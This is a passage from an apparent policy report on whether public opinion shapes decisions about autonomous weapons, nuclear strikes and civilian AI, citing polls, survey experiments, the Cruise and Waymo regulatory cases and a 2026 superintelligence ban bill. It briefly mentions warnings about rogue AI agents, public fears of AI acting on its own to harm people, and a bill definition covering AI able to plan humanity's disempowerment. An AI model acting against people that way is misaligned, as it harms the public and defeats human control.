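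Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Responsiveness*, tested British parliamentarians and American and British government employees in policy roles. They varied the level of public support for nuclear strikes in three scenarios:

- **Iran** uses chemical weapons, and the respondent's country considers using nuclear weapons first.
- **North Korea** carries out a nuclear strike, and the respondent's country considers retaliating in kind.
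- **India and Pakistan** are in a nuclear conflict that the respondent observes from outside.

Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports that high public support made respondents significantly more willing to endorse a first strike on Iran, and more likely to believe that their own country would launch one. The North Korean results were weaker. Public opinion influenced British officials but had no statistically significant effect on American officials or British parliamentarians. Smetana and colleagues suggest that other considerations outweigh public opinion once someone has broken the taboo on nuclear weapons. If the same is true of autonomous weapons, public opposition would restrain a government less after an enemy had used them.

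All groups found India's nuclear threats more credible when the Indian public supported them. Officials therefore use public opinion both to form their own views and to predict what other governments will do.

Chu and Recchia (2022), cited by Allison and colleagues, also found that seeing public opinion data changed high-level politicians' views on international issues. In *Soldiers, Pollsters, and International Crises*, Lin-Greenberg (2021) found that public resistance made military officers, who are unelected, wary of recommending force. This matters for autonomous weapons because Pentagon officials can approve them without a vote in Congress.

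All these experiments measured what people said about situations that researchers described, not actual decisions. The Knesset experiment also described a public that was already paying attention, with extensive media coverage, demonstrations and letters. It is good evidence that lawmakers respond to a vocal majority, but much weaker evidence of how they treat a quiet one.

Voters can also affect policy by choosing leaders who already agree with them. Tomz and colleagues tested this by asking Israelis and Americans to choose between invented parties or candidates whose policies and personal details varied at random. Security policy affected their choices as much as economic and religious policy did, and far more than gender, race or experience. But the Israeli respondents saw each party's security policy in a short table and had to say whether the two parties differed on it before they chose.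 Voters in a real election aren't prompted this way. The policies also ranged only from "dovish" to "hawkish", and a hawk could support or oppose autonomous weapons.

### Why an 80% majority can be politically weak

In the ITIF poll, 79% of Americans wanted a human to make the final decision before lethal force is used. But the issue had low salience, as only 12% had heard a lot about the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which was partly about that principle.

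Suppose a congressional district has 100,000 voters and 80,000 of them want a human to approve every use of lethal force. If 1% of those 80,000 would change their vote over the issue, a representative who ignores them risks losing 800 votes. If 5% of the other 20,000 would do so, perhaps because a local factory makes drones, a representative who sides with the majority risks losing 1,000. The smaller group has more influence in this example because its members care more.

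Even attentive lawmakers may misjudge what the public wants. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, compared seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024 of 4,852 foreign policy professionals and 13,687 members of the American public. The professionals consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was.

Kertzer and colleagues explain the error with a simple model, in which a person's estimate of public opinion is a weighted average of their own view and their stereotype of the public. The more similar to themselves they think the public is, the more weight they give their own view. If an official's support for a policy is 70 on a scale of 100, their stereotype of public support is 30, and they give their own view a weight of 0.25, their estimate is 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 30, or 40. If the public's actual support is 60, the estimate is 20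 points too low.

This research was about isolationism, so it cannot show which way officials misjudge opinion on autonomous weapons. A defence official might assume people accept any weapon that protects troops, or that they fear every military use of AI. No survey appears to have asked legislators to estimate the share of their voters who want a human to make the final decision.

Other research that Kertzer and colleagues review attributes such errors to the people politicians meet, such as corporate interest groups and unusually active constituents. Kertzer and colleagues expect corporate lobbying to matter less in security policy, where costs and benefits are usually spread widely. Weapons procurement is probably an exception, since contracts go to particular companies and districts. The police in North Dakota had a similar advantage over the public, because their lobbyist was in contact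 with the committee that rewrote the drone bill, while most of the public was not following it.

American nuclear weapons remain in Europe although much of the public dislikes their presence and many parties oppose it. The United States keeps just over 100 of them in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. Onderco (2025), in *Europe's Nuclear Umbrella*, argues that the policy lasts because few people give the issue much weight. Control therefore passes to ministry officials, who think they have a responsibility to allies and to long-term security. These officials respond to public pressure with symbolic steps, such as attending meetings of the nuclear ban treaty as observers.

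Onderco does not think this is necessarily undemocratic, since democracies also leave interest rates to central banks. The comparison partly fits autonomous weapons, which are technical and which officials understand better than voters do. But the main public objection to them is moral, and expertise in weapons does not settle whether a machine should be allowed to kill.

Officials also have a reason to be cautious about polls on subjects that people seldom think about. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, argues that knowing and caring little about nuclear weapons helps explain why the American public is more willing than national security professionals to support using them. Members of the public who knew or cared more were less willing. Opinion on autonomous weapons could also change if people paid more attention, though nobody knows in which direction.

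### Council, committee and treaty forum

Public opinion is most likely to affect a decision when objectors can reach the lawmakers voting on it. San Francisco's supervisors received emails and faced a protest outside City Hall in the week between two recorded votes on deadly robots. They could tell without a poll that the issue had become important to the public, and residents could see how each of them voted.

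Pressure from protesters is strong but not necessarily representative. The protesters may have spoken for most of the city or for a small part of it, and supervisors could not tell which from the protest alone. Kertzer and colleagues describe active constituents as one source of error in judging public opinion, so a council can respond quickly to pressure and still misjudge what the public wants.

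Congressional committees can settle wording in private and put it inside a much larger bill, as the Senate Armed Services Committee did with its rules on autonomous weapons. Members learn about public opinion mostly through polls, many of which have a sponsor with an interest in the result. To hold senators accountable, a voter who wants a human to approve every shot would have to find the clause, understand that "ultimate human responsibility" does not require this, and work out which senators supported it. Few people will do that over an issue that would not change their vote.

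Any government can block a treaty at the CCW, and citizens can influence only their own government. Most Americans and Russians polled by Ipsos opposed autonomous weapons, but their governments have led the resistance to a binding treaty. More public support in countries that already favour a treaty, such as Austria, would therefore do little to produce one within the CCW, whereas a change in Washington might remove one of the main objectors.

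### Leaders who shape the opinion they cite

A government that cites a favourable poll may have helped to produce that result. In a 2012 survey experiment by James Golby, Kyle Dropp and Peter Feaver with 5,500 American adults, support for using force abroad fell by 7 points when people read that senior military officers opposed it and rose by 3 points when they read that officers favoured it (*Public Endorsements by Senior Military Influence American Attitudes*, CNAS, 2013). Their later paper, *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (2018), drew on nearly 12,000 interviews and concluded that senior officers can "nudge" public attitudes under certain conditions.

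These effects are small, but they can determine whether a strike has majority support. If 48% of people support a strike before officers comment, an endorsement would raise support to 51% and open opposition would lower it to 41%. A president could then claim majority support for the strike only if officers endorsed it.

Lin-Greenberg's finding that public resistance makes officers cautious suggests that officers and the public influence each other. Officers who expect the public to object may advise against force, and their doubts, if they became known, would increase public opposition. Agreement between the officers' final advice and the final poll therefore would not show whether the officers' doubts or the public's opposition came first.

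Arms control is probably even more open to this kind of influence. Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on public support for arms control* summarises a survey in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland, with a follow-up experiment in the first two. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf argue that because arms control is so technical, people know little about it and judge treaties by simple ideas that politicians and experts can use to sway them. Jungherr and colleagues likewise expect people to rely on mental shortcuts when they judge military AI, since few encounter it directly. A president who called a treaty on autonomous weapons a gift to China could therefore change many people's opinion of it.

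Leaders cannot have created all the opposition to autonomous weapons, because most Americans already opposed them in 2013, long before the parties argued about the subject.

Politicians can also act without persuading the public. Sarah Maxey, a political scientist at Loyola University Chicago, concludes from the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq that the main challenge for American democracy is leaders who misuse or bypass public consent.

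### How to tell who leads whom

Agreement between policy and public opinion is weak evidence that either influenced the other. *Public attitudes toward the use of force and presidential crisis responses*, a dissertation, compares American opinion with presidents' decisions in international crises from 1949 to 2001 and concludes that presidents largely followed the public. But the speeches presidents make before they act may shape opinion, and an event such as an attack on Americans can move both the public and the president.

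A better test would randomise what lawmakers know about public opinion and then record how they vote. The yearly council votes on police equipment under California's AB 481 would suit this test. Researchers could poll residents in many cities and send the results to a randomly chosen half of the councils before the hearing. If those councils voted more in line with their residents' views than the other councils did, the information must have caused the difference.

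Testing whether officials influence residents requires a second experiment, in which randomly chosen residents read a statement by their mayor or police chief before answering the same poll. Comparing its effect with that of the first experiment would show whether councils follow residents more than residents follow officials.

No study appears to have randomised what lawmakers know about public opinion on armed robots, drones or autonomous weapons and then followed their votes. Kreps and Wallace's experiment on drone strikes tested how cues from officials and critics affect the public. The Knesset and nuclear experiments tested how public opinion affects decision-makers, but they covered other kinds of force and involved no real votes.

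The California experiment could miss an effect if it only counted yes and no votes, because councils may renew most equipment policies with little argument. Researchers would do better to record whether councils added conditions, such as a ban on robots using force, and to include enough cities to detect such rare changes.

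## Whether the same pattern holds for AI that acts outside war

Driverless cars and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) already act without a person approving each step. Americans judge them much as they judge autonomous weapons. Most want humans in control, but far fewer choose a ban when they can choose a milder rule. But officials have reacted differently to incidents. California suspended one company's driverless cars 22 days after an injury, while the Dallas police robot led to few new laws.

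### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), published after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, reports that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed.

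The downside mentioned in that wording falls mainly on the companies, so the answers can't show what respondents would give up themselves, such as a cheaper service or a new medicine.

In a Quinnipiac poll, 47% of respondents wanted companies to slow AI development, and 30% wanted them to stop work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published 12 days earlier, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Most of its respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

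When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. A treaty on autonomous weapons, or a rule that a human must approve an AI's actions, addresses the fear of autonomous agents better than the fear of people misusing AI.

Democrats and Republicans agree on the principle of human control here too. In a late September AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports similar shares in both parties. This is close to the 79% who said in a February ITIF poll that a human should always make the final decision before lethal force is used.

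### Support for a principle, a ban and a cost

The best evidence on wording comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*. In June 2026 the institute, which polls on the risks of advanced AI, gave 1,007 likely voters a series of forced choices between policies. Voters preferred safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, but they preferred the same ban, in identical words, to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

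Support for the ban was 42 points higher when the alternative was no rules. Most voters who pick a ban in a poll may simply be rejecting the status quo. The institute described its standards option in some detail, which could have made it more attractive, but that alone can't explain a 42-point gap.

Polls that ask only about a ban should therefore be interpreted carefully. In a late September survey of 1,000 registered voters by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, 58% opposed companies building superintelligence, defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, also reports that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Some of the opponents would probably accept superintelligence under strict safety rules.

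People usually still prefer caution when a question weighs it against a benefit. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

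The Fox result differs from the weapons polls, in which support rose by 14 or 15 points when respondents supposed that other countries were developing the weapons. People may see more need to match a rival's weapons than its chatbots, but only a randomised experiment could confirm that.

A University of Maryland survey (2025) found that majorities of both parties backed five proposals for domestic AI rules, even though respondents found the argument that regulation harms innovation fairly convincing. Majorities of both parties also backed a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons.

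### Low salience, except near home

Few people vote on their concern about AI, just as few vote on their opposition to autonomous weapons. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, calculates that a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

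People have reacted more strongly to data centres. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% of adults opposed new ones in their area in August 2026, up 12 points since early spring, while their broader views of AI stayed stable. New York and Texas paused permits for large data centres. Residents can see a proposed building and go to a hearing about it, as San Franciscans could with the police robots. Their reasons often concern electricity bills and water, so their opposition is weak evidence of how they view AI that acts without approval.

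### Driverless cars as a test of incidents

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The car hit her, stopped, then pulled towards the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide two days later, its chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

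The department objected to the company's conduct as well as the car's driving. It accused Cruise of failing to show it footage of the dragging, which Cruise denied. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. It might have kept its permits if it had been more candid, so the case can't show how much the injury alone mattered.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

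No elected body voted in either case. The state could act quickly because the companies needed state permits to operate, and an official can suspend a permit without a new law. Dallas police needed no permit for their robot, and Axon voluntarily stopped developing its Taser drone.

State regulators can also override local objections when they issue permits. In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission, whose members the governor appoints, let Cruise and Waymo charge for robotaxi rides at all hours, although San Francisco officials objected. The city's supervisors, who would vote on deadly police robots, had no vote on this decision.

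In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill, backed by the Teamsters union, to require a trained human aboard heavy autonomous trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that existing regulation was enough, and vetoed a similar bill in 2024. Unlike the campaign against autonomous weapons, the bills had the support of a large group of workers whose jobs depended on the result.

Neither the Cruise injury, which ended the company, nor Waymo's safety record has had a clear effect on public opinion. The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. The share who said yes rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in early 2023, months before the Cruise injury. It was 66% in early 2024, in the first survey after the injury, and 61% in 2025.

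Fortune reports that, in Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, which makes them about five and a half times as safe by that measure. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu and colleagues surveyed 499 people and estimated that the public would tolerate self-driving cars if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. By Waymo's figures, its cars already meet that rough standard.

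The small fall in fear between 2023 and 2025 could come from safety figures, from riding in the cars or from seeing them pass without trouble. No published poll appears to have measured the same people's fear before and after showing them Waymo's safety record. California's order shows at least that a low crash rate over millions of miles was not enough for officials. A highway patrol officer cannot tell from that rate whether the next car will stop at a closed road.

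### Whether people miss the human or expect mistakes

In the Prague drone experiment, most people switched to the autonomous drone once they read that it endangered fewer civilians. Research on other fields has found that accuracy matters less to acceptance.

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, 2018) reports nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and the military. People disliked machines making moral decisions in all four fields, partly because they thought a machine could neither fully think nor feel. They disliked it even when the machine's decision turned out well. Limiting the machine to advice reduced the aversion, but it was hard to eliminate.

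*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge, found that people resisted medical AI mainly because they believed a machine would overlook what was unusual about them. When students were offered a free stress assessment, 40% signed up if a physician would make the diagnosis, compared with 26% if a computer would. In other experiments, people paid less attention to differences in accuracy when the provider was automated. The resistance disappeared when the AI only supported a human's decision.

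In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that Americans rated proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than those before a human judge. The AI judge's rating rose when people could speak at a hearing and when the decision was easy to interpret. Part of what people missed was therefore fair treatment, some of which a court could provide without a human judge.

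By contrast, Theo Araujo and colleagues surveyed 958 people in the Netherlands for *In AI We Trust?* (2020) and found that, when the stakes were high, respondents often rated automated decisions as highly as those of human experts, or higher. The Dutch respondents judged fairness, usefulness and risk, whereas Bigman and Gray asked whether a machine should make the decision at all, and a person can expect a machine to decide well but still want a human to do it.

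Acceptance also depends on who suffers from the mistakes. Mengchen Dong, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about AI that decides welfare claims faster but less accurately. The public tolerated a modest loss of accuracy for speed, but people who claimed benefits were less willing to accept the AI. Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants would be. Similarly, in the drone polls, Americans supported strikes abroad far more than strikes on American soil.

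Biały and colleagues found that people often base their trust in an AI system on their trust in the institution using it, and that they judge AI differently in settings they associate with care, such as hospitals, than in those they associate with control, such as policing. That might explain part of the contrast between the studies. Only about one in eight papers in their broad review used a survey experiment, so much of the evidence cannot show cause and effect.

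People's attitudes to AI in one field also seem related to their attitudes in others. In a March 2026 CBS News survey of 2,500 adults, people who would not want AI driving their taxi or handling their finances were also more likely to say the military should not use it to analyse intelligence. This fits the finding from nine countries that people who see more benefit in AI are more supportive of its military uses.

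### An experiment on weapons and judges

In *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, Chan and Kurtis (2026) planned an experiment that would directly compare a weapon with a civilian use of AI. About 1,500 American adults would be randomly assigned to read about either autonomous weapons or AI judges. In each case, the AI would either act alone or work under a human who can authorise or override each decision, making four groups of about 375.

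Each participant first chooses between the existing human system and the AI when both produce equal results. The AI then improves in steps of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and the researchers record the step at which the participant accepts it. Those who still refuse see larger improvements, up to 100%. Anyone who refuses at every level on every measure counts as a "never-switcher", a direct indicator of principled opposition.

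Suppose two people reject an AI judge that is no better than a human one, but one would accept it if it were 10% better and the other never would. An ordinary poll would count both as opponents. The experiment would distinguish them, and it would show whether more people would refuse an AI weapon than an AI judge, however well it performed.

It also tests whether participants will give up a small payment to act on their views. Participants can change a $100 donation to an organization that opposes AI in their field, which for the weapons groups is Stop Killer Robots. They earn 75 cents for leaving the donation alone, 50 cents for raising or cutting it by half, and nothing for doubling or cancelling it. The researchers will carry out one randomly chosen participant's decision.

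Chan and Kurtis registered the design before fieldwork began in May 2026, and no results appear to be public. With 375 people per group, a difference of less than about seven points between two groups could be chance, so the experiment could miss a modest gap between weapons and judges.

### The superintelligence bill and the parties

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September, according to the Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

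*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

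As with weapons on police drones, what the law covers depends on the definition. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the bill would criminalise existing AI. The objection is serious because today's best models already match people on many tasks, and the bill's summary does not specify how broad the range of tasks must be.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has opposed slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage. Senator Bernie Sanders has also faced opposition from his own side. Some Democrats dismissed his earlier proposal for a moratorium on data centres as "China First" and "idiocy", according to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated* (2026).

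Voters split much less. In a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 63% of Republicans supported it. But a poll tests party cues only if respondents know who is behind a bill, and few could have known a week after the announcement. The question also offered no milder option, and the AI Policy Institute's result shows that offering one can make a large difference.

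The campaign to ban superintelligence has also drawn support from both sides. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had released *Slaughterbots*, published a statement calling for a ban until there was strong public support and a scientific consensus that the technology was safe. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

Party gaps are wider on how serious the risks are and on working with other countries. The September risk figures are from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and the cooperation question is from a May Fox News poll (2026).

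| View | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Data for Progress, September 2026 | 72% | 63% |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, July 2026 | 68% | 56% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% |
| The US should coordinate AI regulation with other countries | Fox News, May 2026 | About 60% | About 40% |

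The gaps between the parties may be growing. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026) concluded in February that Republicans and Democrats held largely the same views on AI. In the Rutgers survey from late 2024, 56% of Democrats had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans. Since then a Republican president has championed the industry, and Democrats have become the more worried party. Voters taking their cue from the president would explain the reversal, but each poll asked a different question and none tested the cause.

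Neither party has a clear advantage on AI yet. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage in September, but AP-NORC found that 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

### What carries over

| Driver | Evidence outside war | Carries over? | What nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|---|
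| Question wording | The same ban drew 21% or 63%, depending on the alternative | Yes | Whether people would accept a personal cost |
| Claims of accuracy | Aversion persisted after good outcomes; patients gave accuracy less weight when the provider was a machine | Partly | The same design used for weapons and civilian AI, with published results |
| Rivals' progress | Eight in ten chose caution over racing China | Apparently less | A randomised experiment |
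| Incidents | Regulators acted fast against Cruise and Waymo; fear of the cars did not jump | Yes for officials, where permits exist | The same poll just before and after an incident |
| Rules that force a vote | State agencies decided on robotaxis, and San Francisco had no vote | Unclear | Cities with a vote compared with cities without one |
| Lobbying | Newsom twice vetoed a human-operator rule for trucks | Unclear | How much industry pressure affected the vetoes |
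| Party alignment | Agreement on human control, gaps on risk and foreign cooperation | Yes | Naming a bill's sponsors to a random half of respondents |
| Organised campaigns | Signatories from both political sides, but no ban | Too early to tell | Whether the campaign changed anyone's mind |

Public attitudes toward superintelligence have been studied the least. Biały and colleagues found that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks, was almost absent from the empirical studies they reviewed. Their search ended in March 2025, and polls since then have mostly measured opinion at one point in time.

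### Predictions from the weapons record

If party cues work as they did on air strikes, Republican support for the superintelligence bill should fall well below 63% once voters associate it with Sanders and hear Trump attack it. An experiment that told half its respondents who sponsored the bill could test this within a week.

Chan and Kurtis's experiment should find more never-switchers for weapons than for judges, because in the nine-country survey, removing the human lowered support much more for lethal uses of AI than for non-lethal ones. If the two groups are about equal in size, people probably object to machines judging humans in general, not only to machines killing them.

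A serious incident involving an AI agent would probably bring a slower official response than the Cruise injury did. The United States has no agency that issues permits for AI agents, so no official could suspend one the way California suspended Cruise's. The company that made the agent would make the first decision, as Axon did after Uvalde.
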